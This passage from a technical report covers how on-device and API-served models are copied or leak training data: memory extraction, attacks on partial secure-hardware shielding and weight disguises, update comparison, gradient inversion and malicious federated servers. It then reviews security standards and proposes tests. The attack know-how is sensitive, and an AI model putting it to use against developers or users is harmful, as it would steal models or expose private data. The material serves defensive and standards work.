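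The researchers tried 82 apps but could get only 29 to run their models, partly because many banking and loan apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). They had favoured widely used models, so this is not an estimate for all apps. The recovered models were also in use in 347 apps, because many developers buy models from the same suppliers.

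Extra layers of encryption didn't help. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted that as well. The tool still found the models in memory, because the app had to decrypt both layers before using them.

More recent work suggests that protection is still weak. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that a tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps (83%) by automatically writing scripts to run them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) recovered a model from SafetyCore, an Android component that detects sensitive images, just by analysing its files. Downloading a model for each use would avoid storing it on the phone, but an attacker who controls the phone can intercept the model as it loads. Most of the software that runs models is open source, so attackers can easily find where to intercept them.

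In *SoK*, a survey of mobile AI security, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that models are harder to steal when developers use their own encryption methods or AI frameworks, because each app then takes the attacker more work. But Sun and colleagues found one encrypted model in 81 different apps, and an attacker needs to break only one of those apps to get the model.

Apple's operating systems also contain many readable models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* found exposed parameters in 368 of 1,137 model files. This figure is not comparable with the 41% for apps, because it includes copies of the same model from several platforms and because Apple may not regard a model that predicts battery charging as a secret. Readable weights can still help an attacker prepare attacks on other people's phones. In one test, invisible characters changed how a text-message filter classified 13 of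 20 messages. A spammer could look for such tricks on their own phone, where nobody else would see the failed attempts.

### Keeping part of a model in secure hardware

Many phones have a secure area that even the operating system can't read, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole model there can be up to 50 times slower. Designers have therefore tried partial shielding, which keeps some of the model in secure hardware and runs the rest on the phone's graphics chip (GPU). They assumed that the exposed part would be of little use on its own.

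Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested this assumption on five designs. Their attacker first identifies the public model the developer started from and replaces its layers with the exposed ones from the phone. The attacker then sends the protected model a small number of queries and trains the combined model on the answers. The table shows the results for the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy.

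| Design | What the secure hardware keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 91.6% |
| TEESlice | Every weight trained on private data | 31.4% |
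| Full shielding | The whole model | 19.9% |

The first five designs fail because training on private data changes every layer of the public model. The exposed layers therefore contain most of what the developer added, and the public model's layers are reasonable substitutes for the hidden ones. *TBNet* (2024) notes that an attacker who records what enters and leaves the secure hardware can also train a replacement for the hidden layers alone, which is easier than copying the whole model.

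The exposed layers also leak information about the training data. The attacker could tell whether a particular example had been in that data with an average accuracy of 58% to about 70% across the five designs, compared with 50% for guessing.

TEESlice, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues designed, separates the public and private parts of a model before training rather than after. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional pieces on the private data. Only those pieces need protection, because anyone can already download the rest. The researchers report less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier partial designs, with no loss of accuracy.

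However, the low scores for TEESlice and full shielding depend partly on the researchers' limit on the attacker's queries, which was less than 1% of the training set size, or fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10. A phone's owner could send that many in seconds and then keep going. The MixMatch attack needed only 8,000 queries to make a good copy of another CIFAR-10 classifier. Secure hardware could enforce a query budget, but a camera app that classifies 30 frames a second would use up 8,000 queries in less than five minutes.

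### Disguising the weights

Several newer designs, including some for language models, disguise the weights so that the GPU can calculate with them without seeing the originals. ArrowCloak (2025) replaces each weight matrix W with

W̃ = (W + L)DΠ

L is a mask with a simple structure, D multiplies each column by a secret number, and Π shuffles the columns. The GPU multiplies the input by W̃. The secure hardware then puts the columns of the result back in order, divides out the secret numbers and subtracts the mask's effect. These steps take far less arithmetic than the original multiplication.

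Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that such disguises leave the direction of each column largely visible. Suppose a secret column is (3, 4), and the disguise doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to a different position. The public model that the developer started from has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −1). The cosine similarity of (6, 8) is 0.9996 with the first and 0.39 with the second, so the attacker can tell that it belongs in the first position. Scaling it to the first public column's length gives about (2.99, 3.99), almost the original.

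The mask L is harder to remove. The secure hardware changes the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't study one version for long, but this gives the attacker several disguised versions of the same weights. Each mask affects only a few directions, and comparing four versions is enough to identify those directions and subtract the mask.

After a little further training, the copies averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% accuracy against five published designs. An attacker with the undisguised weights got 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same small training set got 62.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the copies' lead of about 28 points over the public-model attacker is far too large to be chance. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also reports breaking ArrowCloak through its masks.

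Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the attack they had designed for the older methods. Several earlier disguises also looked secure until someone designed an attack for them.

The new disguise is about as slow as ArrowCloak. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak, and the GPU ran for only about 5 milliseconds. Almost all the time was spent disguising data, moving it and restoring the results. BERT-Base has 12 blocks, so a full pass would take nearly 11 seconds. The prototype ran Python in the secure area, and better software would probably shorten the run time considerably.

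Other recent designs rely more on hardware isolation. *TZ-LLM* (2025) uses TrustZone, the secure area in many Arm processors, to protect a language model's weights from a phone's owner. Memory is a major difficulty, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in its tests takes up about 8 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. *FlexServe* (2026) is designed to protect both the weights and the user's data from an attacker who has taken over the core of the operating system.

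A developer should test any of these designs on the actual model and phone before relying on it. In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce published attacks and defences for on-device models. Many had no public code, and some that did performed worse on real models than their papers reported.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

A device owner who keeps old versions of a model can compare them with new ones. If the developer has retrained the model on additional data, the comparison filters out most of what the versions have in common and leaves traces of the new data.

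*Updates-Leak* (2019) describes attacks that need only the two versions' outputs. The attacker sends both versions the same inputs and records how the outputs differ. One neural network condenses these differences, and another turns the result into a guess about the new data. To train both networks, the attacker repeatedly updates a similar model with known examples and records how its outputs change. If the developer has added a single example, the attacker tries to infer its label or reconstruct it. If there are several, the attacker tries to estimate the mix of labels or reconstruct the whole set.

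These attacks also work through an inference interface. A provider that offers an old and a new version side by side lets any customer compare them. Withdrawing the old version helps, although an attacker may have saved its answers to a fixed set of questions.

Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared versions of language models. Their differential score for a phrase of tokens t₁ to tₙ adds up the changes in probability:

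DS = Σᵢ [p_new(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − p_old(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose the new data contains a customer's password reminder, and the attacker compares it with a stock phrase. Each has three tokens.

| Phrase | Old probabilities | New probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password reminder | 0.30, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Stock phrase | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.80, 0.92 | 0.03 |

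The new model is still much more likely to write the stock phrase than the reminder, so an attacker who had only that version might overlook it. Ranking phrases by the difference between versions puts the reminder first. A second measure, differential rank, counts how many phrases of the same length have a higher score, so the top phrase has a rank of zero. An attacker can't score every possible phrase but can build phrases one token at a time and keep the most promising.

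Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that such comparisons could reveal surprisingly detailed information about changes in the training data. The leak appeared with several datasets and training methods, so it wasn't peculiar to one model. Language models have grown much larger since then, and we can't tell from these experiments how much a current one would reveal.

Fine-tuned models are an obvious target because the base model is often free to download. If a company fine-tunes a public model on its customers' emails and puts the result on phones, every phone owner can compare the two models. If the company sends an adapter instead, the file contains only the changes to the public model.

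The comparison can also reveal what a developer has removed. If a developer retrains a model to stop it repeating customers' phone numbers, the numbers become less likely in the new version, so their scores are strongly negative. Anyone who saved the old version can find the numbers by comparing it with the new one.

Developers can reduce the leak by combining many people's data in each update, because an update based on ten customer records reveals much more about each record than one based on a million. Differential privacy also limits what a comparison can reveal, but if a developer trains several releases on the same records, the ε values add up. Two releases with an ε of 2 can have a combined ε of 4.

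### Recovering inputs from gradients

In federated learning, the server can sometimes calculate a phone's data directly from the weight changes that the phone sends. Take a single linear layer, which turns an input x into

z = Wx + b

For training, the phone calculates the gradient of the loss ℓ, a measure of the model's error. Let gᵢ be the effect on the loss of a small change in zᵢ. Then

∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = gᵢ

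so dividing a weight's gradient by the corresponding bias gradient gives xⱼ, provided gᵢ isn't zero.

Suppose the input has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and gᵢ is 0.4. The phone sends weight gradients of 0.08, 0.36 and 0.20 and a bias gradient of 0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the exact pixel values. If the phone takes one training step and sends the changed weights instead, the result is the same because the step size cancels out.

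Combining examples makes this harder. If the phone adds the gradients for a second picture with pixels 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and a gᵢ of 0.1, the division gives 0.28, 0.74 and 0.46, a blend of 80% of the first picture and 20% of the second. But many neurons output zero and have a zero gradient for some inputs. If only one picture in the batch activates a neuron, that neuron's gradients still reveal the picture exactly.

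For deeper networks, the server can search for an input x′ that would have produced nearly the same gradients:

minimise ‖∇ℓ(x′) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

This gradient inversion works best when the phone trains on a few examples and sends the result after one step. Larger batches and more steps on the phone make it harder. Text can leak in a simpler way, because a language model looks up each input token in a table and training changes only the rows for tokens that occurred. Unless the model uses the same table to produce its output, the server can tell from the changed rows which words the user typed, though not their order.

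### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of many phones' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of phones shares a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 7, 12 and 20, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A and B share the number 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 44.

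| Phone | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 31 + 58 | 96 |
| B | 12 − 31 + 44 | 25 |
| C | 20 − 58 − 44 | 18 |

The three values add up to 139, or 39 modulo 100, which is 7 + 12 + 20. Each value on its own looks random. If C disconnects partway through, its numbers don't cancel, so practical versions let the remaining phones jointly recover what the server needs to remove them.

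The sum may still reveal an individual phone's update. If the server secretly controls B and C, it can subtract their updates to get A's. The same attack works on a group of 100 phones if 99 of them are fake, so phones need some assurance that the others are genuine. The server can also estimate one phone's update by comparing the sums from two rounds that differ only by that phone, but the estimate is rough because each phone's update changes between rounds.

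A malicious server can mount stronger attacks because it chooses the model the phones train. It can send A the normal model and send everyone else a version in which the neurons of one layer never activate. The other phones' gradients for that layer are then zero, so the layer's sum is A's update alone. Phones can prevent this by checking, for example through a public log, that they all received the same model. A valid signature on the model isn't enough, since the server's operator may be the developer who signs it.

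The server can also send everyone the same malicious model. Suppose three phones each hold one picture, and the pictures' average brightnesses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The server sets one neuron to activate above a brightness of 0.4 and another above 0.6, and connects both to the rest of the network in the same way. The first neuron's summed gradients contain the second and third pictures, while the second neuron's contain only the third. Subtracting the second neuron's weight gradients from the first's leaves a scaled copy of the picture with brightness 0.5, and dividing by the difference in their bias gradients recovers the picture. Secure aggregation works correctly throughout, but it conceals only which phone the picture came from.

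With thousands of phones, the server needs many more neurons to separate the pictures, and an expert inspecting the model might notice such an unusual layer. A phone can't easily spot it, but its software can refuse models whose structure differs from an approved one, although a model with an approved structure can still contain malicious weights. Noise gives more dependable protection. If each phone caps the size of its update and adds a little random noise before masking it, the sum can satisfy differential privacy even when the server is malicious, as long as enough of the phones are honest. The phone's software can also limit how many rounds it joins, since every round gives the server another chance to learn about the same person.

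## What a standard for model interfaces would require

Customers usually have to rely on a provider's own claims about how well its interface resists extraction and inversion. A common standard could specify what each part of the interface must do and give outsiders a way to check it. By December 2026, several organisations had published security standards or drafts for AI. Most list these attacks among the risks providers should consider but don't define how much resistance is enough.

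### Standards and drafts

The most specific finished text is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European standards organisation ETSI adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies need not follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer that offers an API to outside customers *shall* apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. The standard gives a rate limit as an example but no number, so a provider that allows 60 requests a minute and one that allows 4,000 could both comply. Developers *should* also check that a model's outputs don't let users reverse engineer the model or its training data.

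ETSI also recommends considering model inversion when assessing threats. It defines inversion as inferring sensitive information about training data from a model's outputs, which doesn't cover reconstructing a patient's question from a stolen embedding. The standard doesn't define model extraction.

For updates, developers must provide security patches where possible and publish hashes of any model components they share. A hash reveals an altered file only if the attacker can't replace the hash as well, so a published hash protects less than a signature. The standard doesn't mention rollback or freeze attacks.

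Two other provisions could increase the risk of leaks. ETSI suggests that developers offer preview access and versioned APIs so that other companies can prepare for a new model. But a customer with access to both the old and new models can compare them for traces of new training data. Companies that run AI systems must also log what users do, which is hard to reconcile with a private inference service that promises to keep no record.

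The US equivalent is less advanced. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The project got this name in October, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project page, last updated that month, lists a concept paper and an outline but no public draft.

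The outline NIST (2026) published in January covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machines will fail. NIST intended to release the first drafts by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The volume on generative AI, the main target of distillation, is planned for later in the series.

NIST treats extraction as one way for data to leave a system. The outline calls for protections that stop people from obtaining a model's algorithms or training data through normal use, and for automated monitoring that detects attempts to extract information. Each organisation decides which alerts are serious enough to act on.

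The overlay format could hold more precise rules. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for an organisation to fill in, and an overlay can recommend values for them. The outline does this for only one of its 11 sample controls, vulnerability scanning, where it specifies when to scan. A later draft could recommend a query budget in the same way.

NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, is broader. It organises advice on AI risks around NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

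ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published standard 27090 on security threats to AI systems in October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its stated purpose is to provide information about the consequences of these threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. This suggests that the standard offers guidance more than requirements a provider could meet or fail.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, includes extraction in its 2025 list of ten major risks for language-model applications. It lists extraction under "Unbounded Consumption", together with attacks that overload a service or run up its owner's bill. OWASP recommends rate limits and restrictions on log-probabilities and logit bias. This advice is sound, but it sets no thresholds. The grouping may also lead developers to look only for heavy users and miss a distiller whose accounts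 each send just a few hundred requests.

### Rate-limit headers and attested connections

The IETF has narrower but more precise work under way. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, define two lines that a server can add to its responses. One describes the limits, and the other shows how much of each limit remains. A model provider could send, for example:

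`RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=100;w=60,"monthly";q=50000;w=2592000`

This allows 100 requests in 60 seconds and 50,000 in 30 days. A client that sends 100 a minute would use up its 30-day allowance in 8 hours and 20 minutes. The draft therefore gives providers a standard way to announce a query budget as well as a rate limit. Providers can set these limits in requests, bytes or simultaneous requests, but not in the tokens that AI providers charge for. A provider could propose tokens as a new unit for the draft's public registry, to which experts can add units.

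The rate-limit headers that Polli and colleagues describe don't enforce anything. They leave out access control and the choice of limiting algorithm because their aim is to help clients slow down before the server refuses their requests. Someone trying to extract a model could use the same information to stay just below every limit.

Some optional parts of the draft could help attackers more. A header can include a "partition key", which shows whose allowance a request is using. If a provider works out that 20 accounts belong together, gives them one shared allowance and sends them all the same key, the attacker learns which accounts the provider has linked. The draft also has an error message for abnormal usage that can name the limits the client exceeded. A provider worried about extraction should omit the key and name only limits it already publishes.

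The draft's status is uncertain. Version 11, from May 2026, was due to expire on 24 November. Pardue reviewed the previous version in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* and thought its technical design seemed sound, but judged the document not ready, mainly because of many small problems.

Private inference needs a standard for attested connections, because a client has to know that its encrypted connection ends inside the enclave it has checked. Otherwise the operator could pass along a genuine attestation from one machine and read the client's traffic on another. IETF participants have drafted ways to prevent this by tying an attestation to a TLS connection. These methods wouldn't stop an attacker who had stolen the keys that sign attestations, a theft that TEE.fail demonstrates.

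### What the law requires

Four sets of rules, three from the EU and one from the United Nations, create binding duties for some interfaces:

| Rule | What it covers | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate cybersecurity, including measures against "confidentiality attacks" where appropriate | Which attacks count, and how well a system must resist them |
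| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Whether copying a model through its answers is a failure of cybersecurity |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products | Security updates, secure ways to distribute them, and protection of data and software from tampering | How much a model's answers may reveal |
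| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle software updates | A managed update process that protects updates from tampering | Whether the weights stay secret |

The Cyber Resilience Act would cover a phone or camera that runs a model. It mostly doesn't apply to a model that customers reach only through an online interface, unless a product can't work without that service.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives more detail on how to meet Article 55. To prevent the theft of weights, its security chapter asks signatories to encrypt stored weights and harden any interface that can reach them, and it mentions limiting the rate of output as one method. Even if a company did all this, someone could still copy a model's skill through distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

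Regulation 156 also affects how a carmaker protects against rollback. After a failed update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If the previous model leaks training data, the carmaker may not want to restore it. Entering a safe state, such as driving without the faulty feature, would comply with the regulation and keep the rollback protection in place.

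None of these rules gives customers a number for comparing providers, mainly because nobody has agreed on how to measure a leak.

### Measuring what a response leaks

An obvious measure of leakage is the amount of data in a response. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits of information, so an answer of 1,000 tokens carries about 2 kilobytes. Twenty log-probabilities per token, at 32 bits each, would total 80 kilobytes. By this measure, the log-probabilities leak almost 40 times as much as the text.

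That number is only an upper limit, because some data is much more useful to an attacker than other data. A distiller would learn more from 2 kilobytes of worked mathematics than from 80 kilobytes of log-probabilities for small talk. GPT-5.4 mini's short reasoning summaries also helped attackers considerably more than you would expect from their length.

A more useful measure is how well a known attack performs within a stated budget. Evaluators should report the number of queries and accounts, the cost, the model's version, the attack, and the student model. They should also compare the trained student with whichever performs better, the same student before training or the same student trained on freely available data.

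The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. In the experiment on GPT-5.4 mini, reconstructed reasoning added 7.6 points on MATH500 compared with training on answers alone, but only 3.8 compared with training on R1's public traces. A provider should report the smaller figure.

A small benchmark may not measure such a difference reliably. MATH500 has 500 problems, so the margin of error for the difference between two scores near 75% is about 5.4 points if we treat them as independent. The 3.8-point gain falls within that margin. Comparing the two students problem by problem would narrow the margin, but training each student several times could reveal further variation. A standard test would therefore need more problems and repeated training runs.

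It would also need several query budgets, since an attack that fails with 1,000 queries may succeed with 15,000. Testers could report results for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. At Opus 5.5's prices, 100,000 queries of 200 tokens with 1,000-token answers would cost $2,080, which is affordable for a commercial audit.

A standard should not turn these results into a simple pass mark, because a new student model or attack might produce a larger gain next year even if the provider's interface stays the same. The test is more useful for comparing providers at the same time and for checking whether a provider's new defence works.

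### Sharing signals between providers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share information about suspected distillation, but the industry has no common format for doing so. If each company reported the payment method, network and number of requests for a suspicious group of accounts, the companies could see which groups are probably connected without sharing the queries themselves.

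A shared record could contain:

- a disguised identifier for the payment method or network
- the period and number of requests
- the kind of evidence, such as coordinated timing or repeated prompts
- the provider's confidence in it
- a date for deleting the record

Hashing an identifier doesn't disguise it well enough. A 16-digit card number with a known six-digit bank code and a check digit has only a billion possible values, and a computer can hash them all quickly. Private set intersection, a form of multi-party computation, is safer because it lets two companies find the identifiers they have in common without revealing the rest. A dishonest company could still submit invented identifiers to see which ones match, so the system would need its own rate limit.

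Privacy law is a reason for companies to share as little as possible. An identifier for someone's payment card is personal data even after a company disguises it, and honest customers may not expect their provider to send it to a competitor. The companies should use the records only to investigate abuse, delete them on schedule, and tell people how to correct mistakes.

Sharing also raises competition concerns. The largest providers could use a shared list to exclude a rival, and a start-up listed by mistake might lose access to every leading model at once. Each provider should therefore decide for itself, using its own evidence as well as the shared record. An independent body could run the exchange and keep prices, capacity and customer lists out of it.

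Requiring independent evidence from more than one provider would reduce wrongful bans. Suppose an honest company uses five providers, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it. If a single flag led to a ban everywhere, the company would have a 4.9% chance of losing all five. If a ban required flags from at least two providers, the chance would be about 0.1%. The real figure for the two-flag rule would be higher, because unusual but honest behaviour that triggers one detector will often trigger another.

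### Candidate requirements and tests

The following table is an original synthesis of the evidence on each control, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Part of the interface | Candidate requirement | Test a third party could run |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Hide token lengths and timing in streamed answers | Record answers on many topics, train a classifier on the traffic and report its false alarms |
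| Credentials | Tie each access token to a key that stays with the client | Copy an access token to another machine and check that the server refuses it |
| Cache | Keep each customer's cache separate | Send the same prompt from two accounts and compare response times |
| Response fields | Never allow log-probabilities and logit bias in one request | Try the attack on the final layer from an ordinary account |
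| Accounts | Make accounts expensive to collect in bulk | Try to obtain 1,000 accounts and report the cost |
| Query budget | Apply one total to accounts that share a payment method | Open 20 accounts with one card and try to exceed the total |
| Distillation | Publish results for stated budgets | Train students on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers |
| Training data | Limit the repetition of memorised text | Plant unique strings in the training data and try to extract them |
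| Reasoning blocks | Accept a block only in its original account, conversation and model | Replay blocks in each wrong context |
| Update channel | Reject old, expired, mixed or wrongly signed updates | Send a test device one faulty update of each kind |
| Encrypted weights | Give each device its own key | Take the key from one test device and try it on another |

Some of these tests need only a few attempts, because a server either checks which account a reasoning block belongs to or it doesn't. Tests of a model's behaviour need many more. If 300 independent attempts to make a model reveal its reasoning all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. The result applies only to the prompts that the tester tried, and a more skilful attacker may do better.

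The training data test needs the developer's cooperation, since someone has to plant the strings before training. The tester should plant strings at several frequencies and report each result separately, because strings that appear once show the risk to text like a private letter, and those that appear 1,000 times the risk to text like a popular book.

A common format for reasoning blocks would also help, even though only the provider that made a block can decrypt it. Providers repaired their blocks separately in 2026. If every block carried the same kind of readable label, software for publishing transcripts could find and delete blocks from any provider. The server would still have to verify the context itself.

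A tester should repeat the relevant tests on every route to the model, including cloud platforms and resellers, because a certificate that covers only the developer's own API could be misleading.

Standards bodies could start with connections, credentials, reasoning blocks and updates, where right and wrong behaviour is mostly clear and engineers already know how to check it. For distillation, they could standardise how providers report test results but leave out a required score until independent groups have repeated the tests.

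### Published limits and ageing rules

One objection to any public standard is that attackers will read it too. For example, an attacker can use the published settings of Dai and Dong's decoy system to work out how to avoid the decoys by splitting sessions.

This objection applies much more to detectors than to hard limits. A monthly budget of 50,000 queries works just as well when everyone knows it, and customers would discover it anyway when the server refused their queries. A detector's threshold should stay secret, but the standard can include the test procedure without disclosing each provider's settings.

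Attackers can also use test results. If a provider is publicly certified to detect 90% of campaigns with more than 10,000 queries, a distiller may stop at 9,000. Providers could publish a broad grade and give details only to regulators and large customers under a confidentiality agreement. Small customers would know less, but that seems acceptable to keep the detector useful.

Another objection is that standards change more slowly than attacks. In 2024 researchers were extracting information from log-probabilities, and by July 2026 they were replaying encrypted reasoning. Providers had mostly fixed the replay problem by August. By contrast, ETSI took eight months to turn an already published technical specification into a European standard, and NIST proposed a series in August 2025 that it expected to finish in 2027.

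A standard written in 2024 could have banned combining log-probabilities with logit bias without mentioning reasoning blocks. But a general rule that a server must check the context of any encrypted data it accepts back from a client would have covered reasoning blocks too. Standards bodies can put general rules like this in the main text and keep the attacks, student models and query budgets in an annex that they revise every year. The registry of units in the rate-limit draft works similarly, since experts can add a unit without reopening the whole document.

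### Small users, researchers and auditors

Identity checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student may not have a credit card, and a researcher may have good reasons not to show a company their passport. Large distillers can pay people to pass the checks for them, so strict checks might exclude more honest users than attackers.

Providers can reduce the burden by asking for more evidence only as usage grows. For example, anyone might be allowed to send 100 requests a day without proving who they are. This works only if accounts, or anonymous credentials, are hard to obtain in bulk. The table therefore measures the cost of obtaining 1,000 accounts and doesn't require a particular identity check. A provider could meet the requirement with deposits, payment history or a waiting period.

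Strict rate limits also hinder independent audits, because auditors, like extractors, often send thousands of systematic questions from new accounts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 responses, an auditor needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one, which takes a month at 1,000 requests a day.

Altered answers are a worse problem for auditors than refusals. If a provider subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers, an auditor whose questions resemble theirs might record errors that ordinary customers never see, and publish a false result without knowing it.

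A standard could require providers to offer approved auditors larger query budgets, unaltered answers and protection from automatic bans. An independent body should approve the auditors, since a provider might otherwise reject its critics. A provider that knows which accounts belong to auditors could also give them better answers or apply stricter safeguards, so auditors should repeat a sample of their questions through ordinary accounts that the provider can't identify. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the auditors should report the difference.
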